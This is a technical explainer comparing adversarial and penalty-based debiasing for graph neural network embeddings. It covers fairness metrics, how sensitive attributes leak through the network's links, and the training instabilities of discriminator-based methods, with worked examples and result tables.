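# Adversarial and penalty-based debiasing of graph representation learning: how the two compare on fairness and utility

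## How graph embeddings come to carry sensitive attributes

Graph representation learning, a branch of machine learning, turns each node of a network into a vector of numbers. A node can represent a member of a social network, a bank client or a defendant in a court case. The vector, called the node embedding (written h), summarizes the node's own data and its position in the network. Other programs use the embeddings to classify people, predict missing links or recommend products.

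Embeddings often carry more information than the task needs. An embedding trained to predict credit risk, for example, may also reveal the client's gender. A sensitive attribute, written s, is a property on which decisions should not depend, usually gender, race, age or region. Once the embeddings carry s, decisions based on them can differ between groups even if s was not an input. There are two main families of remedies. Adversarial methods train the encoder against a second network that learns to predict s from the embeddings. Penalty-based methods add a measure of group difference to the training loss, or build a restriction into the encoder. Either can lower performance on the intended task, so comparing them requires measuring how much utility each keeps for a given reduction in disparity.

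### From a network to vectors

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges, or links, that join pairs of them. An adjacency matrix A records the links, with a 1 wherever two nodes share one. Most nodes also come with features, such as age, hobbies or payment history. A graph neural network (GNN) computes embeddings from the features and the links together, in repeated rounds of message passing. Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks*, give the general form of round k for a node v:

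hᵥ⁽ᵏ⁾ = COMBINE( hᵥ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾, AGGREGATE({ hᵤ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ : u ∈ N(v) }) )

N(v) is the set of v's neighbours, and h⁽⁰⁾ is the node's features. AGGREGATE pools the neighbours' current vectors, often by taking their mean or sum, and COMBINE merges the result with the node's own vector. After k rounds, a node's embedding reflects everything within k steps of it.

The graph convolutional network (GCN), one of the most popular GNNs, computes each round as a matrix product, H⁽ᵏ⁾ = σ(Ã H⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ W⁽ᵏ⁾). The rows of H are the node embeddings, W holds trainable weights, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Ã is the adjacency matrix with a link added from each node to itself and the entries scaled down according to how many neighbours the nodes have. Multiplying by Ã therefore amounts to taking a weighted average over each neighbourhood.

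Most of the fairness research concerns two tasks. In node classification, a classifier takes one embedding and predicts a label, such as whether a client will default. Only some nodes have known labels, and the model predicts the rest. In link prediction, the model takes two embeddings and scores how likely they are to be linked, commonly by converting their inner product into a probability. Friend recommendation, an everyday example of link prediction, shows why fairness between pairs matters. A recommender that follows existing ties will keep suggesting people of the user's own religion or ethnic group, and Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) warn in *On Dyadic Fairness* that such suggestions lead to segregation over time.

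Utility means performance on the intended task. Papers report it as accuracy, AUC (the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one), F1 (a combination of precision and recall), or prediction error for numeric targets.

### Measuring the difference between groups

Most papers take s to be binary and compare two groups. The demographic parity gap, ΔDP, is the difference between them in the rate of positive predictions:

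ΔDP = | P(ŷ = 1 | s = 0) − P(ŷ = 1 | s = 1) |

Here ŷ is the predicted label. Some papers speak of statistical parity and write ΔSP for the same quantity. The equal opportunity gap, ΔEO, makes the same comparison but only among nodes whose true label y is positive:

ΔEO = | P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = 0) − P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = 1) |

Take ten loan applicants, where 1 means creditworthy:

| Applicant | Group (s) | True label (y) | Prediction (ŷ) |
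|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The model approves four of the five members of group 0 (80%) and two of the five members of group 1 (40%), so ΔDP is 40 percentage points. It approves all three truly creditworthy members of group 0 and one of the two in group 1, so ΔEO is 100% − 50% = 50 percentage points.

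A perfect classifier would reduce ΔEO to zero on this table but leave ΔDP at 20 points, because 60% of group 0 and only 40% of group 1 are truly creditworthy. Closing the ΔDP gap would require wrong predictions, so some of the tension between fairness and utility comes from the metric, regardless of the debiasing method.

For links, Li and colleagues compare pairs of nodes instead of single nodes. The dyadic parity gap is the difference in average predicted link probability between same-group pairs and cross-group pairs:

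| E[ f(u,v) | sᵤ = sᵥ ] − E[ f(u,v) | sᵤ ≠ sᵥ ] |

where f(u,v) is the predicted probability. Kariotakis and Konar (2026), in *FairProp*, explain why it uses probabilities and not yes-or-no decisions: link predictors normally produce a ranking, and a ranking has no natural cut-off.

This metric can indicate parity while a model systematically ranks some kinds of pair lower than others. Suppose a model gives links between two men an average score of 0.8, links between two women 0.4, and mixed links 0.6. If there are as many male pairs as female pairs, same-group links also average 0.6, so the gap is zero even though links between women score lowest on average. *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity* (Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an earlier finding of this problem.

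All three gaps describe predictions, while leakage describes how well s can still be predicted from the embeddings after training. Researchers usually measure it by training a new classifier, called a probe, on the frozen embeddings. Leakage can be high even when the prediction gaps are small, since a classifier may not use the information about s in its inputs. Leakage still matters because embeddings get reused and because the information can remain in a system's outputs. *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2026) describes attacks on recommenders that use embeddings of entities and their relations. The attacks inferred users' gender from the recommendations alone, with accuracy well above chance.

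The same few graphs recur throughout the literature:

| Graph | Nodes | Links | Task | Sensitive attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 67,797 users of a Slovak social network | friendships | predict working field | region |
| Pokec-n | 66,569 users of the same network, from other provinces | friendships | predict working field | region |
| NBA | 403 basketball players | Twitter connections | salary above the median or not | nationality (US or overseas) |
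| German | 1,000 clients of a German bank | similar credit accounts | good or bad credit risk | gender |
| Bail (Recidivism) | 18,876 defendants in US state courts | similar criminal records and demographics | bail or no bail | race |
| Credit | 30,000 credit card holders | similar spending and payment patterns | will default or not | age |

Dai and Wang (2021) assembled the first three in *Say No to the Discrimination*, which introduced the debiased network FairGNN. Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik (2021) built the other three in *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning*, and derived the links from the people's own records. The choice of attribute also varies. Oldenburg and colleagues, for example, use gender on the Pokec graphs.

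### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

The obvious remedy, deleting the column that holds s before training, has limited effect because other columns act as proxies. A postcode can stand in for race and an occupation for gender, so a model that never receives s can still reconstruct much of it.

In *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Mitigating Sensitive Attribute Leakage*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested this on the German dataset by masking one feature column at a time and retraining. The disparity remained when they masked the gender column, and masking other columns that correlated with gender lowered it further.

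Wang and colleagues also found that message passing can change which columns correlate with s, because it mixes the columns of neighbouring nodes. The seventh column of German was almost uncorrelated with gender in the raw data but became highly correlated with it after several rounds of propagation. A list of proxies drawn up from the raw data can therefore miss some of the columns that matter to a GNN. When they trained a GCN on German with the four columns most correlated with gender in the raw data masked, ΔDP fell from 35.2 points to 11.4. When they chose the four columns by their correlation after propagation instead, ΔDP fell to 8.3, and AUC fell from 74.1 with no masking to 72.8. Masking helped much less on Credit, where either list of four columns reduced ΔDP only from 12.9 to 12.0.

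Links also carry information about s. Sensitive homophily is the tendency of nodes with the same sensitive attribute to be linked. In *FMP*, Jiang, Han and colleagues (2022) measure it as the fraction of links that join two nodes of the same group, and report about 95% for both Pokec graphs and 72% for NBA. Dai and Wang count 842,961 same-region links out of 882,765 in Pokec-z.

These percentages should be compared with the share of within-group links expected by chance, which depends on group sizes. In Pokec-z, the larger region has 1.84 times as many users as the smaller one, so about 54% of links would fall within a region if users chose friends without regard to region. The actual share is 95%, about 41 percentage points higher. For NBA, the same calculation gives 61%, and the actual share of 72% is only about 11 points higher.

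With homophily of 95%, anyone who knew where a user's friends live could infer the user's region with near certainty. Deleting the region column leaves those friendships in place. *Fairness-Aware Graph Neural Networks* (Chen, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) lists three places where bias can enter a GNN: the features, the graph structure and the aggregation step. Deleting a column addresses only part of the bias in the features.

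### How averaging over neighbours sharpens the groups

The aggregation step can make s easier to infer even when each person's features reveal little about it. For example, a feature that is a weak proxy might have mean 0 in group 0 and mean 1 in group 1, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, so the two distributions overlap heavily. If the feature is normally distributed and the groups are of equal size, guessing the group with a cutoff halfway between the means is right 69% of the time.

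Now let each node replace its value with the average over 10 neighbours, each of which has a 90% chance of belonging to the node's own group. The mean for group 1 becomes 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 and the mean for group 0 becomes 0.1, so the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.8. But averaging also cancels most of the individual noise. A single neighbour's value has variance 1 from the feature plus 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 from the uncertainty over the neighbour's group, so the mean of ten such values has variance 1.09 / 10 = 0.109 and a standard deviation of about 0.33. The group means are now 2.4 standard deviations apart, up from one, and the same guessing rule is right 89% of the time.

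| | Before averaging | After, 90% own-group neighbours | After, 60% own-group neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between group means | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Standard deviation within a group | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Gap in standard deviations | 1.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Correct guesses of the group | 69% | 89% | 61% |

Averaging over neighbours can also make s harder to guess. In the last column, where only 60% of a node's neighbours come from its own group, averaging shrinks the difference between the groups faster than it removes noise.

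Jiang and colleagues proved a general condition for this in random graphs with bell-shaped features. They measure bias by an upper bound on the mutual information between s and the node's vector, which is how much one reveals about the other. One round of GCN-style averaging raises this bound whenever the number of neighbours times the square of the factor by which the gap shrinks exceeds 1. In the example, the product is 10 × 0.8² = 6.4 for the 90% graph and 10 × 0.2² = 0.4 for the 60% one. Denser networks need less homophily to meet the condition. With ten neighbours per node, roughly two thirds must share the node's group, while with a hundred, about 55% is enough.

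A theorem of Li and colleagues bounds the distance between the groups' mean embeddings after one round of averaging. In most practical graphs, the bound is the old distance times a factor below 1, plus an error term that depends on the spread within the groups. This is compatible with the previous result because the theorem concerns only the distance between the group means, while the previous result concerns how distinguishable the groups are. A penalty computed from the group means alone would therefore shrink as the distance fell from 1 to 0.8, even though a probe would find s much easier to predict.

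*On Graph Neural Network Fairness in the Presence of Heterophilous Neighborhoods* (2022) isolated the same mechanism using synthetic graphs with equally sized classes and equally sized groups, so that any unfairness had to come from aggregation. Where sensitive homophily was high, GNNs designed for graphs with similar neighbours stayed nearly as unfair after the experimenters made the sensitive attribute much less visible in the features. GNNs designed to allow for dissimilar neighbours did better.

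### Models with and without the graph

Dai and Wang measured the effect in 2021 by training three models that used different amounts of the graph. The first was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network that takes only a node's own features. The second was an MLP that also took embeddings from DeepWalk, a method that learns a node's position from random walks along the links. The third was a GCN. All figures are percentages or percentage points, averaged over five runs.

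| Graph | Model | Accuracy | ΔDP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | MLP | 65.3 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Pokec-z | MLP with DeepWalk | 68.6 | 6.9 | 4.0 |
| Pokec-z | GCN | 70.2 | 9.9 | 9.1 |
| Pokec-n | MLP | 63.1 | 3.3 | 7.1 |
| Pokec-n | MLP with DeepWalk | 66.3 | 8.7 | 9.9 |
| Pokec-n | GCN | 70.5 | 9.6 | 12.8 |
| NBA | MLP | 63.6 | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| NBA | MLP with DeepWalk | 66.1 | 10.9 | 8.8 |
| NBA | GCN | 71.2 | 7.9 | 17.8 |

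On Pokec-z, the GCN was 4.9 points more accurate than the MLP, but its ΔDP was 6.1 points higher. The middle model fell between the two on every measure, which suggests that the links add information about region however a model uses them. The NBA results are less clear, because the GCN's ΔDP is within noise of the MLP's and the test set has only about two hundred players.

The comparison also sets a baseline for debiasing methods. On Pokec-z, ignoring the graph lowers ΔDP from 9.9 to 3.8, with an accuracy of 65.3%, so a fair GNN is worth using only if it does better than that.

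The literature tends to overstate how certain it is that this pattern generalises. *Chasing Fairness in Graphs* (2023) states as fact that GNNs are less fair than MLPs, because neighbour aggregation amplifies bias. Wang and colleagues' figures support this for the GCN, which had a ΔDP of 35.2 points on German, against 29.3 for the MLP. But another GNN in the same experiment, the graph isomorphism network, had a gap of only 13.6 points. On Credit, using the graph slightly raised the disparity for both GNNs and did not meaningfully improve AUC, with the best GNN within about 0.1 points of the MLP.

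Newer encoders still show the problem. In October 2026, Kariotakis and Konar reported gaps for APPNP, a GNN that applies an ordinary network to each node's features and then spreads the outputs along the links. Without debiasing, its ΔDP was 3.5 points on Credit, 5.2 on Pokec-z, 6.6 on Pokec-n and 18.4 on Recidivism. The Pokec-z figure is about half of what Dai and Wang had measured for the GCN, though accuracy was also lower, at 67.6%. Changing the encoder alone can evidently move the gap by several points, which matters when comparing debiasing methods that use different encoders.

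### The objective that both families share

Most methods that intervene during training minimise some version of

L = L_task + λ · D(h, s)

L_task is the ordinary loss on the labels or links. D is a dependence term that increases with the amount of information the embeddings carry about s; some methods compute it from the predictions instead. The fairness weight λ sets how much D counts relative to L_task. At λ = 0 the model trains on L_task alone, and as λ grows the encoder gives up more task performance for the same reduction in D.

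The value of the weight λ means little outside the paper it comes from, because papers define the loss differently. Agarwal and colleagues, for example, multiply the task loss by 1 − λ and set λ to 0.6, and their second term compares a node's embedding with the embeddings of altered copies, including one with its sensitive attribute flipped. Kariotakis and Konar list the extensive tuning of this weight among the main drawbacks of the approach. It is therefore best to compare methods by varying λ and plotting each method's utility against its disparity.

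Adversarial methods define D as the success of an adversary, a discriminator network that learns to predict s from the embeddings while the encoder learns to make those predictions fail. Penalty-based methods either define D as a divergence penalty, a formula for how much the groups' embeddings or predictions differ, or replace the term with a constraint inside the encoder.

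## Training embeddings against a discriminator

Adversarial debiasing trains the encoder and the discriminator against each other. Training has worked if the embeddings still support the task but a discriminator can guess the sensitive attribute s no better than chance.

Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, brought the technique to fairness research. They used tabular data with no links between people, consisting of 45,222 census records with gender as s and about 100,000 hospital records with race as s. They took the idea from domain adaptation, where a classifier trained on one source of data has to work on another, and the adversary predicts which source an example came from. They also described an alternative that needs no second network, maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how far two distributions differ. They wrote that it was not yet clear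 when to prefer one over the other.

### One round of training

Let a(h) be the discriminator's output, its predicted probability that a node with embedding h has s = 1. Its score is

V = E[ log a(h) | s = 1 ] + E[ log(1 − a(h)) | s = 0 ]

The first term averages over group 1 and the second over group 0, and the logarithms are natural. V approaches its maximum of 0 when the output is close to 1 throughout group 1 and close to 0 throughout group 0. A discriminator that always outputs 0.5 scores 2 · log 0.5 = −1.386. Adversarial methods use V as the dependence term in the loss and look for

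min (encoder, task classifier)  max (discriminator)  L_task + λ · V

One round of training has three steps:

1. The encoder computes embeddings for a batch of nodes.
2. With the encoder fixed, the discriminator takes one or more gradient steps that raise V.
3. With the discriminator fixed, the encoder and the task classifier take a gradient step that lowers L_task + λ · V.

After the last round, the developer discards the discriminator and keeps the other two networks.

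Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, merged the second and third steps into one. They placed a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the discriminator. The layer passes embeddings forward unchanged, and on the way back it multiplies the gradient by −1. With L_adv = −V as the discriminator's own loss and μ as the learning rate, the updates are

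θ_enc ← θ_enc − μ ( ∂L_task/∂θ_enc − λ · ∂L_adv/∂θ_enc )

θ_adv ← θ_adv − μ · λ · ∂L_adv/∂θ_adv

The minus sign inside the first bracket is the only difference from ordinary training on two tasks. With a plus sign, the encoder would learn to make s easier to predict. The layer works with any standard optimiser, which explains much of its appeal. But it also makes both networks update at the same time, each using the other's old parameters, which affects stability.

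The design has changed little since. *Personalized Pricing in Social Networks with Individual and Group Fairness Considerations* (2025) and *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing* (2025) still attach a discriminator to the final-layer embeddings of a GNN.

### What the best discriminator measures

Suppose the encoder is fixed. Let p₁(h) and p₀(h) be the probabilities of embedding h in group 1 and group 0. Each value of h contributes

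p₁(h) · log a(h) + p₀(h) · log(1 − a(h))

to V, and the discriminator can choose a(h) separately for each h. Setting the derivative p₁/a − p₀/(1 − a) to zero gives the best output:

a*(h) = p₁(h) / ( p₁(h) + p₀(h) )

Now let m = (p₁ + p₀)/2 be the average of the two distributions, so that a* = p₁/(2m) and 1 − a* = p₀/(2m). Substituting these into V gives

V* = E[ log(p₁/m) | s = 1 ] + E[ log(p₀/m) | s = 0 ] − 2 · log 2

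Each of the two averages is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. Half their sum is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) between the groups, so

V* = 2 · JSD(p₁, p₀) − log 4

JSD is zero when the two distributions are identical and reaches its maximum of log 2 (about 0.693) when they do not overlap. If the discriminator is the best possible, an encoder that lowers V therefore also lowers the JSD between the groups' embeddings. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) proved the result in *Generative Adversarial Nets* for image generators, where the two groups are real and generated images.

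If the groups differ in size and V averages over all nodes instead, the discriminator's best output becomes P(s = 1 | h), and V* equals the mutual information between h and s minus a constant. For groups of equal size, the mutual information equals the JSD.

Suppose the embedding is a single binary feature that equals 1 for 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0. The best discriminator outputs 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8 when the feature is 1, and 0.2 when it is 0. Each group contributes 0.8 · log 0.8 + 0.2 · log 0.2 = −0.500, so V* is −1.00 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and the JSD is (1.386 − 1.001)/2 = 0.193. The other rows of the table repeat the calculation for features that predict the group better or worse.

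| Feature is 1 in group 1 / group 0 | Best outputs for feature 1 / 0 | V* | JSD | Correct guesses of s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 1 / 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 100% |
| 80% / 20% | 0.8 / 0.2 | −1.001 | 0.193 | 80% |
| 60% / 40% | 0.6 / 0.4 | −1.346 | 0.020 | 60% |
| 50% / 50% | 0.5 / 0.5 | −1.386 | 0 | 50% |

Between the second row and the third, JSD falls to about a tenth of its value, while the discriminator's advantage over guessing falls only from 30 points to 10. The adversarial term is nearly flat close to the solution, so when an encoder is also trained on a task loss, the term does little to remove the last of the leakage unless λ is very large.

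At the minimum, the embeddings are independent of s, and so is every prediction computed from them alone. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) defines a fair representation this way because the independence holds even for tasks not yet known. However, training may not reach the minimum. Goodfellow and colleagues proved convergence assuming that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and that training adjusts the distribution of outputs directly. Real training adjusts the parameters of neural networks, and *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) notes that the proof does not apply to them because it depends on convexity.

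### Bose and Hamilton's filters

Bose and Hamilton (2019), in *Compositional Fairness Constraints for Graph Embeddings*, extended Edwards and Storkey's approach to graphs. They began with the example of a user who presses a button labeled "Please ignore my gender when recommending movies" and expects every recommendation to be independent of gender. A system with millions of possible links cannot enforce this independence separately for each one. But a link's score depends on the user only through the user's embedding, so making the embedding independent of gender is enough.

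Other users might press a different button, or several. Ten attributes allow 1,023 different combinations, too many to train a model for each. Bose and Hamilton instead trained one filter per attribute, a small network fₖ that takes an embedding and returns another of the same length. For a user who wants the set S of attributes ignored, the final embedding is the average of the filters' outputs:

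h_S = (1/|S|) · Σ fₖ(h), summed over the attributes k in S

At every training step, the program draws a new set S of attributes, including each attribute with probability 0.5. A separate discriminator predicts each attribute from the averaged embedding, and the encoder's loss includes only the terms from discriminators for attributes in S.

The random draws of S train the filters to work together. When S contains only age, the loss does not penalise the age filter for letting gender through, so averaging its output with the gender filter's would reintroduce information about gender. But when S contains both attributes, the gender discriminator takes the average as input, so the loss favours pairs of filters whose combined output hides both gender and age.

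Bose and Hamilton set λ to 1,000 and updated the discriminators five times for every encoder step, which they found necessary to give the encoder a useful signal. They then measured leakage with one probe per attribute, each with the same capacity as the discriminator. A probe can show that information remains, but its failure does not prove that a different probe would also fail.

They tested the method on three graphs. MovieLens-1M holds about a million film ratings by 6,040 users, and the sensitive attributes were gender, age and occupation. Freebase15k-237 is a database of facts about 14,940 entities, where the task is to fill in missing facts. It has no personal attributes, so they used the three most common entity types, such as "award nominee", as the sensitive attributes. The Reddit graph links about 367,000 users to the communities they commented in. Its sensitive attributes were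 whether a user had commented in each of ten randomly chosen popular communities.

| Graph and measure | No adversary | Separate model per attribute | Combined filters | Uninformed guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens: gender leakage (AUC) | 0.712 | 0.532 | 0.511 | 0.500 |
| MovieLens: age leakage (F1) | 0.412 | 0.333 | 0.313 | 0.367 |
| MovieLens: occupation leakage (F1) | 0.146 | 0.131 | 0.121 | 0.126 |
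| Freebase: leakage of first type (AUC) | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Freebase: leakage of second type (AUC) | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Freebase: leakage of third type (AUC) | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Freebase: mean rank of the right answer (lower is better) | 285 | 320 | 542 | |

For age and occupation, the uninformed guess is always the most common category.

On MovieLens, the combined filters removed nearly everything the probe could detect, but they also raised rating error (root mean squared error) from 0.865 to 1.01. This 17% increase is well above the "roughly 10%" that Bose and Hamilton give as their summary for MovieLens and Reddit. The filters also sharply reduced the difference between men's and women's average predicted rating for each film, averaged over all films.

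On Freebase, the method did badly on both fairness and utility. Leakage stayed near 0.8, and the correct answer's average rank worsened from 285 to 542.

The two graphs differ in how much the task depends on the attribute. Gender is a weak predictor of which films a person will like, and even from the unprotected MovieLens embeddings, a classifier could predict gender with an AUC of only 0.712. An entity's type largely determines which facts can be true of it. Only a nominee can have a nomination, so an encoder that predicts nominations well has to represent who the nominees are. Bose and Hamilton also presume that this explains the difference. When separate models each hid one type, leakage was almost as low and the mean rank was only 320, so most of the loss in performance on Freebase came from hiding three types at once.

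Combining filters had mixed effects elsewhere. On MovieLens, it hid each attribute better than a model trained for that attribute alone, probably because age, gender and occupation are correlated. On Reddit, it hid them less well and slightly lowered link prediction performance. The combined filters still generalised to combinations of attributes that never occurred in training, with leakage on Reddit only 0.025 AUC higher than for combinations seen in training. With 20 to 50 sensitive communities, leakage on held-out combinations was between 0.52 and 0.57 AUC.

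None of these encoders was a GNN, so the experiments involved no message passing. For MovieLens and Reddit, the encoder was a table with one trainable vector per node. Dai and Wang's FairGNN later attached an adversary to a GNN.

### A weak or outdated discriminator

V equals 2 · JSD − log 4 only for the best discriminator. Any other discriminator scores lower and so understates the difference between the groups. In the 80%/20% example, a half-trained discriminator might output 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.8 and 0.2. V is then −1.18, which would correspond to a JSD of 0.10, about half the true figure. A discriminator that always outputs 0.5 would indicate no difference and give the encoder no gradient. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) concludes more generally that lowering a lower bound on the JSD does not guarantee that the JSD falls.

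An outdated discriminator can do more harm than a weak one. Suppose the discriminator has learned the outputs 0.8 and 0.2 and then stays fixed while the encoder keeps training. The encoder minimises V by giving feature value 0 to everyone in group 1 and feature value 1 to everyone in group 0, rather than by mixing the groups. This lowers V to 2 · log 0.2 = −3.22 and makes the old discriminator wrong about everybody, but a new discriminator would guess every person's group correctly. Leakage has therefore risen from 80% correct guesses to 100%, even though the training loss improved.

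The usual remedy is to update the discriminator more often than the encoder. Goodfellow and colleagues used one discriminator step per generator step, which they described as the option needing the least computation, and relied on the generator changing slowly. Bose and Hamilton needed five discriminator steps. Wang, Khalili and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Fair Representation Learning in Knowledge Graph with Stable Adversarial Debiasing*, trained the discriminator for twenty passes through the data for every encoder pass.

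### A discriminator that is too strong

Training the discriminator to its optimum at every step is best in theory but fails in practice, and Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) explained why in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*. If the two distributions do not overlap, a perfect discriminator exists, and its output is constant around every data point. Its gradient there is therefore zero, which gives the encoder no direction in which to update.

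The JSD also does not change with the distance between groups that do not overlap. If one-dimensional embeddings place all of group 0 at position 0 and all of group 1 at position 1, the JSD is log 2, its maximum. Moving group 1 to position 0.001 leaves it at log 2 because the groups still do not overlap, so bringing them closer does not improve the encoder's objective. Arjovsky and Bottou wanted a softer measure that takes distance into account, and several of the divergence penalties provide one.

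They demonstrated the problem by freezing an image generator and training a new discriminator, which sometimes reached perfect accuracy in fewer than 50 iterations. Over 4,000 iterations, the gradient that reached the generator shrank by up to five orders of magnitude. Graphs with strong sensitive homophily may have the same problem, since averaging over neighbours makes the groups easier to separate before debiasing starts.

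One remedy is to change the encoder's loss. For a node in group 1, the encoder originally minimizes log a(h). If the discriminator outputs 0.999, the slope of this loss with respect to the discriminator's final score (the number it converts into a probability) is 1 − 0.999 = 0.001. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed minimizing −log(1 − a(h)) instead, which has a slope of 0.999 at the same point, about a thousand times as steep. However, Arjovsky and Bottou found that this replacement made updates highly unstable, and *Stabilizing Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), a survey, also associates it with more oscillation.

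Edwards and Storkey tried to keep the encoder and discriminator evenly matched. They skipped the discriminator's update when its accuracy exceeded a threshold such as 90%, and the encoder's update when the discriminator's accuracy was below a threshold such as 60%. They reported that this "sometimes improves results" but gave no figures. On a graph where 90% of nodes belong to one group, such thresholds would need adjusting, because a discriminator that always guesses the larger group is already 90% accurate.

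### Collapse to constant embeddings

If the encoder gives every node the same embedding, no discriminator can do better than chance, and V takes its lowest possible value, −1.386. Unlike the previous failures, this is a correct solution to the adversarial part of the problem, and only the task loss penalizes it.

The λ needed to make the encoder discard a feature depends on how closely the task and the attribute are related. Suppose the 80%/20% feature is the encoder's only input and always equals the label. Passing it on unchanged gives a task loss of 0 and a V of −1.00. A constant embedding gives a task loss of log 2 = 0.693, the loss of a coin flip, and a V of −1.386. The constant embedding has the lower total loss when λ exceeds 0.693/0.385 = 1.8. If the label were independent of the group, the adversarial term would not favor discarding the feature at any λ.

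If the embeddings collapse and become identical, everyone receives the same prediction, so ΔDP, ΔEO and leakage all look perfect and only the utility metrics show the failure. Edwards and Storkey guarded against this with a third loss term, which measures how well a decoder can reconstruct the original data from the embedding. *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models* (2019) sets a minimum utility as a constraint and removes as much information about s as that allows. The user then chooses how much utility to keep, which is easier to interpret than a value of λ.

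### Cycling

Even when the gradients are useful, the two networks can circle around the solution without reaching it. The standard example is the game f(x, y) = xy, where one player chooses x to lower f and the other chooses y to raise it. In debiasing, x can be the difference between the groups' mean embeddings on some scale, and y the weight that a linear discriminator puts on that difference. The solution is x = y = 0, where the groups' mean embeddings are equal and the discriminator gives the embedding no weight.

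Suppose x is positive. The discriminator raises y to exploit the difference, and the encoder responds by lowering x. By the time x reaches zero, y is large, so the encoder pushes x below zero. The discriminator then lowers y until y is also negative, and the pattern repeats with the groups swapped.

If both players move at once with step size η, the updates are x ← x − ηy and y ← y + ηx. Expanding the squares shows that each step multiplies the squared distance from the origin, x² + y², by exactly 1 + η². The distance therefore grows at any step size, though more slowly when η is smaller. With η = 0.1, the squared distance grows by a factor of 1.01 per step and 1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.70 over 100 steps, so the distance itself grows by a factor of about 1.64.

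*A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) compares this update rule with two others. In the alternating rule, the update to y uses the new x instead of the old one. In extrapolation, each player first takes a trial step, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient from the original position. The distances below follow from the paper's formulas with η = 0.1 and a starting point of x = 1 and y = 0.

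| Update rule | Distance from the solution after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1.64 |
| Alternating | between 0.98 and 1.03 |
| Extrapolation | 0.61 |

Alternating updates keep circling the solution at about the same distance, but the average of all positions so far approaches it, to within about 0.2 after 100 steps and 0.02 after 1,000. Averaging does not make simultaneous updates converge, because they spiral outward faster than averaging can compensate. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) shows that in all games of this product form with many variables, simultaneous updates diverge at any step size, while alternating updates stay bounded if the steps are small enough.

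Recent theory also favors alternating updates over simultaneous ones. In *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*, Nan, Iyengar and colleagues (2025) studied games in which each player's choices lie in a bounded set, so neither update rule can diverge. They proved that the averaged alternating updates approach the solution at a rate of 1/T after T steps, provided the equilibrium is not on the edge of the set. Their numerical analysis suggests a rate of only 1/√T for simultaneous updates. At these rates, reducing the error tenfold would take ten times as many steps with alternating updates and a hundred times as many with simultaneous ones.

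These results are evidence against the gradient reversal layer, which updates both networks simultaneously. The xy game is a counterexample to Ganin and colleagues' claim that their procedure converges to a saddle point, the solution of such a game. The layer often works in practice, and a small change to the game suggests why. If the discriminator's loss also includes a penalty of (c/2)y² for large weights, simultaneous steps of 0.1 spiral inwards for any moderate c above 0.1. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks a network's weights a little at each step, adds such a penalty.

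Direct evidence for the other remedies comes mainly from work on images. Gidel and colleagues applied averaging and extrapolation to a generator trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and improved two measures of image quality by 4–6%. They did not test whether more stable adversarial training produces fairer embeddings.

### Stability measured on a graph

Wang, Khalili and Zhang tested a stability remedy on the MovieLens-100K graph, which has 943 users, 1,682 films and 100,000 ratings. They trained a GNN to predict which of five ratings a user would give. Their discriminator received the true rating along with the user's embedding, so the embedding could improve its predictions only through information about gender that the rating did not already explain. This suits their fairness measure, which takes the difference between men and women in how often the model correctly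 predicts a rating level and adds the difference in how often it correctly rules that level out. The reported gap is the largest of the five sums, one for each level. Because the data contains unequal numbers of men and women, the discriminator's loss gave more weight to the smaller group.

The remedy was spectral normalisation, which divides each weight matrix in the encoder by its largest singular value so that no matrix can magnify the difference between two inputs. Each model was run ten times with the same data split and initial weights, and the reported results are means and standard deviations.

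| Model | Accuracy (%) | Fairness gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 40.11 ± 1.59 | 10.29 ± 1.76 |
| Adversary | 41.74 ± 0.28 | 8.42 ± 1.31 |
| Adversary, other weight normalisation | 40.93 ± 0.85 | 7.74 ± 2.45 |
| Adversary, spectral normalisation | 41.53 ± 0.16 | 7.92 ± 0.73 |

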